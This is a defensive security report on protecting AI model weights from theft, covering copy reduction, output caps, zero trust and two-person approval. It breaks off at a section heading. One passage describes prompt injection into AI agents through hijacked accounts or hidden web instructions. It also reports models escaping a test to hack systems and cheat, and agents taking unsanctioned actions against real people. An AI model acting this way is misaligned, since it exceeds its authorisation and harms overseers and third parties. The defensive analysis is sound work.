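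Misuse of a build account can be hard to spot because the account has no owner who might notice a strange login, and it may run at all hours. Defenders can block this route by checking outside code before they use it and by requiring a second person to approve changes to any program that handles the weights. The build account may only need permission to install the serving program, not to read the weights. Serving machines should also be prevented from connecting to arbitrary addresses outside the company, so that a tampered program cannot send the weights to them.

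### An AI agent with an employee's permissions

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. When an engineer connects one to the company's systems, it often has the engineer's permissions, including any privileged access.

Someone who hijacks an engineer's account can give orders to the engineer's AI agent, much as Hacktron used an OpenAI employee's connection to Codex. An outsider can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, without taking over any account. RAND's closest category is prompt-triggered code execution, which it scored at 2 for amateurs and 4 for crime syndicates. RAND warned that these scores could change very quickly.

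The model may also do something that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. They escalated their privileges and moved across systems to get information that would help them cheat, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Later that month, agents in a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

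Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk from AI models with authorised access is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. Most insider-risk programmes cover only people, so an agent may get an employee's access without the checks an employee goes through. The comparison goes too far in some respects, since an agent has no family that an attacker could threaten and cannot carry a disk out of the building. The evidence is also limited, because AISI gave its agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, and neither July incident involved copying weights. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to normal use.

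A simple way for developers to reduce the risk is to give each agent its own account, with fewer permissions than the engineer's. They can then tell from the logs which actions were the agent's. They can also require human approval for anything sensitive and monitor what leaves the network. AISI's security team discovered its incident through unusual data transfers out of the research systems.

### How AI has made hijacking cheaper

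AI also helps attackers hijack accounts. In 2024, RAND expected tailored phishing to be among the first attacks to benefit, because language models were already automating it. By late 2026, models could also do the harder work of getting from an initial foothold to an administrator's account.

The strongest evidence comes from a test that AISI reported on 1 December 2026. AISI built a simulated network, Zero Energy, for a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a US security firm helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The network kept corporate, management and research accounts separate, had a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, and contained no planted way in. The AI models started with a connection to the network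 but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut another short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

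AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines ran automated protection, but no human or AI security team was responding to intruders. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud login services. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

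A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The result is therefore less informative about break-ins from outside but more informative about hijacked accounts. AISI described the starting position as one of "assumed compromise", which is the position of an outsider who has taken over an employee's session. A hijacker would have a small advantage over the models because they would have a working login. But the models did not have to trick an employee at the beginning or move terabytes of data out at the end, and a developer can still stop an attack at both points.

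AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's easier simulated network, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

These costs weaken RAND's classification of attackers, which is based partly on how much money and time they have. An amateur's budget of $1,000 would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. RAND gave amateurs only a 20 to 40% chance of escalating privileges, even at a company with basic security, and did not mark that method as likely to change quickly. For now, the public versions of OpenAI's models have safeguards against cyberattacks that hinder amateurs. AISI ran its test without them.

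That obstacle may not last. Open-weight models run without a developer's monitoring, and AISI found in 2026 that the leading ones did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models may match the December result in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Engadget reported that the NCSC has advised organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. RAND's scores are from 2024, so developers should treat the figures for amateurs and lone professionals as minimums, especially for stolen credentials and privilege escalation.

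## Fewer copies, narrower interfaces and a cap on outgoing data

Hijacking an account may now cost only a few hundred dollars, so a developer should expect to lose control of some accounts. The developer can still limit those accounts' access to the weights by keeping fewer copies, letting people use the model without reading the weight file, and capping how much data can leave the machines that store it.

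A developer has to reduce copies, narrow interfaces and cap outgoing data in roughly that order. A hardened interface on one copy achieves little if another copy is unprotected on a forgotten server, and a cap on outgoing data protects only the copies behind it. RAND describes moving all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls.

### Listing and removing copies

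The security team starts by listing every file someone could use to rebuild the model or something close to it. These include the finished model, late training checkpoints, backups, fine-tuned versions and compressed versions made for cheaper serving. A fine-tuned version contains nearly everything the original does, and a compressed version is easier to steal because it is smaller. Some fine-tuning methods produce only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that is useless without the original model, so a developer can protect adapters less strictly.

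Asking each team what it holds will miss the copies that everyone has forgotten. The security team can look for these by searching its storage for very large files, since few files other than training data are as large as the weights. It can also check the access logs, because any account that read the weights may have written them somewhere else. Copies made before logging began won't appear in the logs, and a search for exact duplicates will miss a copy in another format, so the team has to keep searching.

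For each copy, the list should give its purpose, its owner, the accounts that can read it, the key that decrypts it and a deletion date. The developer should delete any copy for which nobody can name a current purpose. Deleting a file often leaves older versions in backups. If each copy has its own encryption key, the developer can make those versions unreadable by destroying the key, provided that nobody has kept another copy of the key or an unencrypted version of the file.

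The invented developer could cut its copies from 12 to six. Training has finished, so it could delete the copy on the training cluster. It could also merge the three research copies into one, take back the cloud partner's copy, and serve customers from three data centres instead of five. Six copies would remain: two in central storage, one for research and three for serving customers. With fewer data centres, some customers would wait longer for answers, and an outage at one site would remove a third of the service instead of a fifth.

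### Blocking new copies

The list soon goes out of date if researchers can still make copies, and a written policy is a weak way to stop them. RAND recommends enforcing security rules through code wherever possible. It gives the example of millions of emails meant for US military addresses (.mil) that people sent to Malian addresses (.ml) instead. For weights, the storage system should refuse to write the file to any location that is not on the list.

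Developers sometimes still need new copies, such as when they open a data centre. At SL3, RAND expects several people to approve each new copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They set the number of copies in advance, and the system records the copying. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. With 20 people and six copies, the invented developer's 2,400 pairings of person and copy fall to 120, and none of the 20 can act without someone else's approval.

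### How the rules tighten from SL2 to SL5

RAND's benchmarks for copies differ greatly from one level to the next. The percentages are examples, and RAND says more research is needed to set them accurately.

| Level | Where copies may be | How people reach the weights | Limit on outgoing data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2 | On servers only, never on laptops | Relevant staff can read the file, and the system logs each access | None |
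| SL3 | In a few centrally managed locations | Only through hardened interfaces | On some research interfaces, for example 1% of the weights' size a year |
| SL4 | In isolated setups, physically separate from other systems | Through simple, specialised hardware at every outside connection | On all network connections together, for example 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, or inside sealed devices that cannot output the weights | Mostly in person on the isolated network; sealed devices allow only running and fine-tuning | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, in any form |

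At SL2, a researcher may still copy the weights to another server, and the security team may not know at first. The developer must either block copies that break its storage rules or search for them regularly. At SL3, employees can no longer add copies themselves. Machines that hold weights must also be used only for sensitive work, so the developer can't run less secure programs on them or share their hardware with another company, as cloud customers commonly do.

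The example limit at SL3 is 1%, and it applies only to researchers who run their own code on the weights. The example limit at SL4 is 5%, but it applies to everything that leaves the isolated setup over a network, including answers to customers. A developer at SL4 must also meet the SL3 rules, so both limits apply.

At SL4, the limit on outgoing data moves from software to hardware, which makes it harder for an insider or a hijacked account to raise. An administrator, or anyone who takes over the administrator's account, can raise a limit set in software. When the limit is the capacity of a cable, someone has to enter the building and replace the cable to raise it. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the SL4 storage rules, though a more specialised service might.

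The sealed devices at SL5 would resemble the hardware security modules that banks and others use to hold encryption keys. These modules can use a key without revealing it. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI models and listed many unsolved problems, including how to move updated weights between devices during training.

### Using the weights without reading the file

At SL3, RAND offers three ways to give staff access to a model without letting them take its weights.

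The simplest narrow interface is a set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, a function takes in text and returns tokens. For fine-tuning, one function runs data forward through the model and another sends corrections back through its layers, while the weights stay on the server. Before certifying a function, the team has to consider what someone could learn from many calls together. If a function returns a single weight per call, someone who calls it often enough can copy the whole file. RAND warns that functions that let users define their own measure of the model's error can also leak weights.

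Developers can also let researchers run any code they like on a server that sends out very little data. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is less than 0.2% of the invented developer's file. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte. At that rate, a single researcher would need almost 17 years to take out 200 gigabytes, the compressed size the developer should plan for.

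The developer needs to limit the total amount of data taken out under these quotas, as well as the amount each person can take. RAND suggests a maximum of 50 accounts with a quota in one place, and allows 100 people this kind of access in another. Even 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, 30 times the 20 gigabytes that a 1% limit would allow. An intruder who controlled all 50 could remove 200 gigabytes in four months. If 50 researchers share 20 gigabytes a year, each gets about 33 megabytes a month.

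For work that needs more freedom, RAND describes an isolated network in a guarded room. Engineers can run any code there and see as much output as they want, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. This relies on people being unable to take much data away in their heads or on paper. The setup is expensive and hard to expand, and RAND suggests limiting it to 50 people.

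RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that hardened interfaces ease the conflict, because most staff can keep using the model after they lose access to the weights themselves.

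### What researchers lose

People who test the model's answers lose almost nothing by switching to a certified function. Engineers who speed up the serving software can often test it on a file of random weights with the same shape, because speed depends mostly on the model's size rather than the weights' values. Researchers can try new training methods on small models, which RAND's benchmarks for the research environment don't focus on. Certified functions hinder fine-tuning more, because a researcher with an unusual idea may have to wait for the security team to certify a new function.

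Interpretability researchers and people who debug the model lose the most. They often examine individual weights or the intermediate results each layer produces as the model runs, and they often don't know what to look for next until they see the previous result. The popular software for this work doesn't satisfy any of RAND's three alternatives.

An output quota is tight for researchers who study a model's intermediate results. Suppose the invented model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. The intermediate results for one token then take up 3.2 megabytes, so a quota of 1 gigabyte a month covers about 310 tokens, less than a page of text, and a quota of 33 megabytes covers ten. Researchers would have to analyse the results on the server and take out only charts and summaries. RAND acknowledges that developers may need new tools for this, partly so that people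 don't use up a month's quota by accident.

The invented developer might move 130 of its 200 readers to certified functions, give 50 an output quota, and let 20 work in the isolated room. Nobody could then copy the file to an ordinary machine. The 20 people in the room would still have direct access, so the developer would depend on the guards and the ban on devices.

### Weight Enclaves

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, goes further. It proposes a network with no connection to the outside world and, inside it, more tightly restricted areas called Weight Enclaves. The task force, a cross-industry group that Thiergart helps to lead, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft credits the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic among its contributors, though they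 don't necessarily endorse all of it.

All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, runs inside an enclave. The machines run only programs that the developer has tested and digitally signed. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and decides what to try next. In this respect an enclave is stricter than RAND's isolated room, where engineers can run whatever they like. An interpretability researcher who wanted to look at one more layer might have to submit a new program and wait for approval.

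Signing individual programs doesn't entirely solve the problem, because someone could combine approved operations to get data out. Thiergart and colleagues note that current AI accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest either having the hardware check that operations run in an approved order or allowing only larger blocks of code that the developer has verified as a whole.

Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Staff must carry any data that exceeds this limit, such as a full set of weights, on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues treat the limit as a final barrier that should hold even if an intruder has got past every other defence undetected.

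A cap on outgoing data relies on the weights being much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, so a developer needs other controls where this isn't true. To keep the output small, a developer can put data-heavy systems inside the enclave, send out totals instead of raw results, or remove the long reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A powerful model inside the enclave could also send out a plan for an experiment for a less capable model outside to carry out.

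The draft leaves important details open, including the size of the limit and whether an enclave should occupy a rack, a room or a building. It also leaves out the hardest case, a network that includes a public service. Its main example is a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research.

### How long a stolen file takes to leave

The minimum time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the connection's rate. A byte is 8 bits, so the invented developer's 2-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second, the file takes 1,600 seconds to send, or about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

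| Outgoing rate | Full file (2 terabytes) | Planning size (200 gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row corresponds to RAND's SL4 example, since 5% of 2 terabytes is 100 gigabytes, which over a year averages about 25 kilobits per second. Even a limit of 1 megabit per second is about 40 times looser. Compressing the weights reduces the protection a limit gives, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* estimates that it could shorten an attack from months to days.

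These times are useful because a slow theft can fail in more than one way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes thefts by speed. A very fast theft is over before anyone can react. One that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to notice and stop it. One that takes months or years may leave the thief with a model no longer worth having.

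*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* uses a formula for the chance of detection. If the defender has the same probability *p* of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If the invented developer has a 1% chance of noticing each day, a thief who needs 185 days has about a 16% chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs only 18.5 days has an 83% chance. For a theft that takes two years, the chance is below 0.1%. The daily probability won't be constant in practice, but the formula shows why a developer should base its limit on the compressed size of the file.

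The cap must apply to all outgoing connections combined. If 1,000 servers could each send 1 megabit per second, together they could send out the full file in under four and a half hours. The cap must also cover every route besides the network, including portable drives, since one that fits in a pocket can hold 2 terabytes. At SL4, RAND bans digital devices near the machines and recommends removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy.

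### When customers need the output

A cap works best where little data needs to leave, as on a research cluster. A public service has to send out answers all day. Rinberg and colleagues say that hundreds of gigabytes often flow each day in and out of data centres that run models.

Suppose the invented developer has 10 million daily users, and each receives ten pages of 500 words, the average that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes for text. At about six bytes per word, that is 30 kilobytes per person and 300 gigabytes a day. Each of the three serving sites would send out 100 gigabytes a day and use up its SL4 allowance for the year on the first day. Spread over the year, that allowance is about 25 kilobits per second. At roughly four bytes per token, this is enough for only about 800 tokens a second, shared among all of a site's customers.

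The developer could instead set the cap just above what customers need. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar proposal in 2024, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. If the cap were 10% above normal traffic, the spare capacity would be 30 gigabytes a day across the three sites. A thief using only that capacity would need 67 days to copy the full file, or about a week to copy 200 gigabytes. This is much better than no cap, but it only helps if the security team can spot an intruder within days. A fixed cap must also allow for the busiest hour, which leaves far more spare capacity at night.

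A thief might also hide data among legitimate answers, and a cap doesn't distinguish between the two. Rinberg and colleagues showed that checking whether the outputs match what the model should have produced can help detect such theft.

A cap on outgoing data is much less effective if the service sends speech or video. Half an hour of compressed speech at 32 kilobits per second takes up 7.2 megabytes, 240 times as much as the ten pages of text. If all 10 million users listened for that long each day, the service would send out 72 terabytes a day, equal to 36 copies of the weights, and a cap high enough to allow that would not slow a thief down.

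Output limits are also hard to apply to small models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits each. If a developer limited output to 5% of that a year, the entire service could send only about 14 tokens a second. RAND warns that limiting output may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need this protection.

### When data centres train together

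Training spread over several sites is also hard to combine with a cap on outgoing data. Each site works out how the weights should change, and the sites then exchange these changes, called gradients. A full set of gradients has one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the weights. At one byte per number, the invented model's gradients come to 2 terabytes.

Exchanging gradients just once a day would require a connection of about 185 megabits per second, and an intruder could steal all the weights over the same connection in a day. Ordinary training exchanges gradients far more often. Developers can reduce the volume with special methods, but any link that carries a large share of the gradients is fast enough to carry the weights.

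Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make such training impossible. They speculate that staff could instead carry gradients between sites on encrypted disks once a day during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. A 2-terabyte disk every day would move 60 terabytes a month, 1,200 times RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month. Thiergart and colleagues ask for advice on whether developers could protect long-distance network links well enough to use them instead.

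Updates raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The hypothetical developer must send 2 terabytes to each of three serving sites whenever it releases a new version. A low cap on outgoing data would block these transfers, so the developer needs a separate route for authorised copies. That route becomes an attractive target, which is another reason to require several people to approve each copy.

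### The dispute over caps

RAND reports a heated debate among its experts about limits on output. Some called them an incredibly useful way to prevent theft and thought developers could introduce them without significantly limiting legitimate work. Others thought them ineffective and said they would severely harm legitimate work.

The case for capping outgoing data is strong wherever outputs are small. If a research server can send out only 20 gigabytes a year, even a thief with complete control of it needs ten years to remove 200 gigabytes. The cap works even if the developer doesn't know who the thief is or how they got in. Few other defences work equally well against a dishonest engineer, a stolen password and a previously unknown software flaw.

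Critics are right that a cap loose enough for a service with millions of customers may let an attacker copy out the weights in days, and that one tight enough to prevent this would shut the service down. They also have a point that a quota of ten tokens' worth of intermediate results would change how interpretability researchers work.

The two sides may therefore have had different systems in mind. A developer can set different limits in different places. The hypothetical developer could put a strict hardware cap on its research copy and central storage, and a looser cap and close monitoring on its three serving sites. The serving copies would then be the least protected, so protection inside the hardware would help most there.

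Anthropic has used such controls since May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among the measures to protect weights from non-state attackers. The company expected its first attempt to be imperfect.

The system limits the rate of outgoing traffic, which slows the theft of weights because they are so large. It can also block a connection when unusual traffic suggests that someone is removing weights. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief who had compromised much of its network would still find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. This implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits had an unplanned benefit, because finding out how data was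 leaving its internal systems improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

About two and a half years after first publishing its safety policy, Anthropic concluded that this level of protection had proved feasible overall. That is some evidence against the claim that caps severely harm legitimate work, though it is the company's own assessment and covers many measures besides the cap. It doesn't show that the cap would stop a thief. The researchers from Cathedral Systems who broke into Anthropic's business software in 2026 didn't test the cap, because by Anthropic's account they never reached the weights.

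## Controlling privileged accounts with zero trust and two-person approval

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights only while nobody can quietly raise it, and a rule against new copies fails if someone quietly adds a location to the approved list. Some accounts have permission to make these changes, so whoever controls one may not need to get around the cap.

Developers have two main ways to limit privileged accounts. Under zero trust, the system checks the identity, device and need behind every request, whether or not it comes from the company's network. Two-person approval means the system runs a sensitive action only after a second authorised person agrees.

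### How a zero trust system decides

*Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's guide to the subject (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), compares an older company network to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and can then walk freely among the gates, all equally trusted. An intruder who gets past a company's login can move through its network in much the same way. Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside and checks access as close as possible to each resource worth protecting. Permission to use one system does not extend to any other.

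The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request. It consists of a policy engine, which applies the rules, and a policy administrator, a program that carries out the engine's decision. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource, and opens or closes the connection on the policy administrator's command. For model weights, the enforcement point could be a gateway in front of the research cluster.

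The engine uses several kinds of information, shown here with examples for weights.

| What the engine checks | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The account's permissions | May this account ask to fine-tune the research copy? |
| Proof of identity | Did the person use a hardware key in the last minute? |
| The device | Does the company own this laptop, and does it have the latest updates? |
| The resource's requirements | Does this action need a second person's approval? |
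| Time, place and past behaviour | Does this account normally make such requests at this hour? |
| Current threats | Has the laptop contacted an address that known malware uses? |

The company decides how much each signal counts. An engine that checks requests against past behaviour can deny one that would look harmless on its own, such as an administrator's first attempt to restore a backup of the weights.

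These rules suit staff and partner organisations. A developer can't inspect the laptops of millions of customers, so zero trust does little to control what its public-facing service sends out.

### One request to use the weights

Suppose an engineer at the invented developer wants to spend four hours fine-tuning the research copy. The engineer signs in on a company laptop with a password and a hardware key, which proves who they are but doesn't give them access to anything. They then ask to run the fine-tuning function. Software on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.

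The policy engine confirms that the account has the right permission, the company laptop is up to date and the login is only seconds old. The rules for the weights also require a second person, so the request waits until a colleague reads the stated reason and approves the request on another device. The engine records its decision. The policy administrator then issues a temporary credential and tells the gateway to open a four-hour connection to the fine-tuning function only. The server obtains the decryption key, and the engineer never has access to it.

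The checks continue during the session. If someone switches off the laptop's security software ten minutes in, the policy administrator can signal the gateway to cut the connection.

If an intruder steals the engineer's password and login token and sends the same request from another computer, the engine doesn't recognise the device and refuses the request before the colleague sees it. This check is meant to block stolen tokens like those that let Hacktron into OpenAI's code, but it works only if every service that accepts the token also checks the device.

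An intruder who controls the engineer's laptop is much harder to stop, because both the account and the device pass the access checks. The remaining safeguards are the hardware key, which someone has to touch, and the colleague who must approve the request. If the engineer is the thief, only the colleague's approval remains, because the engineer can touch the key.

### From SL1 to SL4

Companies usually adopt zero trust gradually. The *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, divides the process into four stages and warns that it may take years. The guide covers identity, devices, networks, applications and data. CISA wrote it for federal agencies but recommends that all organisations consider it.

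RAND ties each security level from SL1 to SL4 to one of the stages. The third column below follows CISA, and the last column lists some of RAND's own requirements for that level.

| Level | Zero trust stage | How permissions change | What an administrator would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Traditional | Staff set them by hand when they create the account | A password plus a code from a text message or an app; permissions that follow a broad role, such as engineering or IT |
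| SL2 | Initial | Some change later, as circumstances do | A hardware key, needed again after about a minute; a log that nobody can edit; regular removal of old permissions |
| SL3 | Advanced | They change with assessments of risk and of the device's condition | Permissions that expire; a second person's approval for changes to sensitive code; a security review before sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Optimal | The system grants them automatically, just in time and just enough for the task | A stripped-down computer; a wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code through which people use the weights |

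SL1 requires only the "traditional" stage of CISA's zero trust maturity model, which is the starting point and includes almost no zero trust. An administrator's work changes most between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, an administrator can hold a powerful permission all year and use it alone, but at SL3 the permission expires and other people must approve many of its uses. SL4 requires the optimal stage, where the system keeps validating a person's identity after letting them in, according to GovWin's *CISA’s Zero Trust Maturity Model Seeks to Optimize Federal Cybersecurity*. The model has no higher stage, so SL5 keeps the SL4 requirements.

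The stages describe a whole organisation, so they are only a rough guide to how safe one file is. A company could automate permissions throughout its offices and still have a forgotten build account that can read the weights. The invented developer would learn more by assessing the stage of each path to the weights.

RAND also keeps an older rule that, from SL2 up, staff may work with the weights only from the internal network or through an encrypted connection to it. This is compatible with zero trust as long as being on that network is an additional requirement for access and never enough by itself.

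### Login keys and narrow permissions

A hardware login key holds a secret that never leaves it and responds only to websites where its owner has registered it. A fake login page has a different address, so it can't get a response from the key that would work on the real site. Codes from text messages and apps lack this protection. RAND cites a phishing service that could get past such codes and reportedly cost $400 a month.

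At SL2, RAND requires the key for every sensitive interaction, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since it was last used. Sensitive interactions include reading the weights, changing code that can read them, and changing any code or setting that affects the system's security. This requirement limits what malware can do on a laptop while its owner is away. It helps less when the owner is at the desk, because malware can wait until the owner touches the key for an ordinary task.

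The principle of least privilege is that each account should have only the permissions needed for its work. Broad roles make this difficult. If the "engineer" role includes permission to read the weights, every new engineer gets that permission. Rose and colleagues recommend assigning permissions to individuals rather than to everyone who fits a role.

A developer should set separate permissions for running the model, reading the weight file, copying it, and changing other people's permissions. The developer should control the power to grant access as strictly as access itself, and should prevent any account from granting itself permissions.

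### Access that expires

At SL3, nobody has persistent access to the weights. People receive permission for a task and lose it when the task ends, which security engineers call just-in-time access.

Suppose the 20 people at the invented developer who can copy the weights each need that permission for four hours, twice a month. If the permissions were permanent, the 20 accounts would be able to copy the weights for a combined 175,200 hours a year (20 × 8,760). Temporary permissions would cut that to 1,920 hours, or about 1% as much. An intruder who steals one of these accounts at a random moment will then probably find that it can't copy the weights.

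An intruder using a hijacked account can wait for the owner's next task or request access in the owner's name. Waiting gives the security team more time to find the intruder, and another person has to review a request. These controls help less against a dishonest employee, who can steal the weights during a task that really requires access.

### Separate devices for administrators

If administrators read email, open documents or browse the web on the computer they use to manage the weights, one malicious attachment could give an attacker a privileged session. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with media software on an employee's personal computer, according to RAND. The software had a flaw that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

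A developer can give each administrator a second computer, without email or general browsing, for privileged work. At SL4, RAND wants every device with sensitive access to have far fewer features than an ordinary computer, and mentions Chromebooks as an example. Strange behaviour is easier to spot on a machine that does little.

Giving administrators a separate computer doesn't secure a network by itself. Administrators at AISI's simulated company had one, and GPT-6.2 Astra still took over the network, though no security team was responding.

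### Machine and agent accounts

A program that runs unattended has nobody to touch a hardware key. In 2020, Rose and colleagues wrote that the question of how automated security management tools should prove their identity was still open. They warned that such a tool might need only a stored key where a human would need several proofs. An attacker could steal that key, or trick the tool into doing something the attacker has no permission to do.

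Narrow permissions can compensate for some of this. The hypothetical developer could create a separate account for each of its three serving sites. Each account would be allowed to load one copy of the weights onto a fixed list of machines, but not to write the file elsewhere or change permissions. Its credential could expire within an hour and renew automatically only on those machines. An attacker who took over the serving program would still be close to obtaining a full copy of the weights, so the cap on outgoing data and the protection inside the hardware matter more against that attack.

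AI agents need even tighter limits, because people can give them new instructions in ordinary language. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many research experiments without full human review of the code. In their draft SL5 standard, these experiments run in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

An agent also shouldn't count as the second person in two-person approval. If one agent proposes a change and another copy of the same model reviews it, a single hidden instruction might deceive both.

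### Logs that administrators cannot edit

At SL2, RAND requires a logging system that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones, to stop administrators from erasing evidence of a theft. Software enforces this rule, so someone with enough control over the logging machine may be able to get around it.

At SL4, hardware protects the log. The machines can send their entries to an otherwise isolated network through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. Someone who takes over the sending machines can add false entries or stop sending them, but can't change those that have already arrived. An alarm should therefore also go off if entries suddenly stop arriving.

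The records also need protection from unauthorized reading. Rose and colleagues note that stored traffic data helps attackers understand the network, and that the tool holding the access rules shows them which accounts are most worth hijacking.

### Emergency access

Zero trust makes a company depend on the system that makes access decisions. If the policy engine or policy administrator goes offline because of an attack or a cloud provider's mistake, everyone may be locked out, including the engineers who would repair it. Companies therefore keep "break glass" accounts for emergencies, despite the risk.

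A developer can make a privileged account much less useful to a thief by giving it a narrow purpose. For example, an emergency account that can restart the login system doesn't need to be able to decrypt the weights. The developer can also keep the emergency account's credentials offline, require two people to retrieve them, raise an alarm whenever they are used and replace them after each use.

Most of the urgent work on a model service involves stopping something, such as a server that is leaking data. One person should be able to cut off access alone at any hour, but restoring or widening access should require two people. Thiergart and colleagues repeat NIST's caution against requiring two people where public safety depends on an immediate response, and this arrangement largely avoids that problem.

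RAND's SL5 allows no emergency access to the weights. If the company loses a key, it loses the data encrypted with it, and the security rules stay in force even while the service is down. Giving every copy a different key reduces the danger, because the invented developer could then lose one of its six copies and make another. Losing all six keys would destroy a very expensive model, and many companies would hesitate to accept that risk.

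### What needs a second person

Developers use two-person approval mainly for access to the weights, use of the keys that decrypt them, and changes to code that handles them.

At SL3, at least two people must approve each update to sensitive code, because one added line could make the serving software write part of the weight file somewhere else. RAND stresses that there must be no way around this rule, such as a button that forces a change through or direct access to the code files outside the normal tool.

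SL4 also requires at least 24 hours between the proposal of a change to the weights' interface and its approval, so that several people have time to see it and object. The delay defends against an attacker who controls several employees' devices and could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over a network, so an attack that begins on a Friday evening could finish before anyone returns to work. Counting only working hours would be better, because nobody may read the proposal during a weekend.

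### Workflows, split keys and custodians

Thiergart and colleagues allow two ways to enforce the rule. One is an approval workflow, in which software holds a request until someone approves it from a second authorised account. This is convenient and records who approved each request, but the check exists only in the software, so anyone who controls the software can skip it.

Split knowledge enforces two-person approval by dividing the key itself. In the simplest version, a program generates a random string *R* as long as the key *K*. One person receives *R*, and the other receives *K* ⊕ *R*, a string with a 1 wherever *K* and *R* differ and a 0 elsewhere. Either part alone looks completely random, but combining them the same way restores the key, because (*K* ⊕ *R*) ⊕ *R* = *K*. More elaborate schemes let any two of five people restore the key, so it remains available when one of them is away.

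An administrator can't bypass a split key by editing a setting. But once two people combine their parts, the whole key exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine may be able to copy it. Combining the parts is also tedious, so split keys are better kept for rare events, such as opening a backup or replacing a master key, with approval workflows handling everyday requests.

For operations on the weights, the SL5 draft also requires at least one of the two people to be a custodian, someone from the highest of its five vetting tiers. Thiergart and colleagues consider two-person approval especially important because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as defending against a determined state would require.

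Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of stricter protections lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls, along with tighter procedures for changing its systems. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement how carefully the approvers read each request.

### When two accounts are not enough protection

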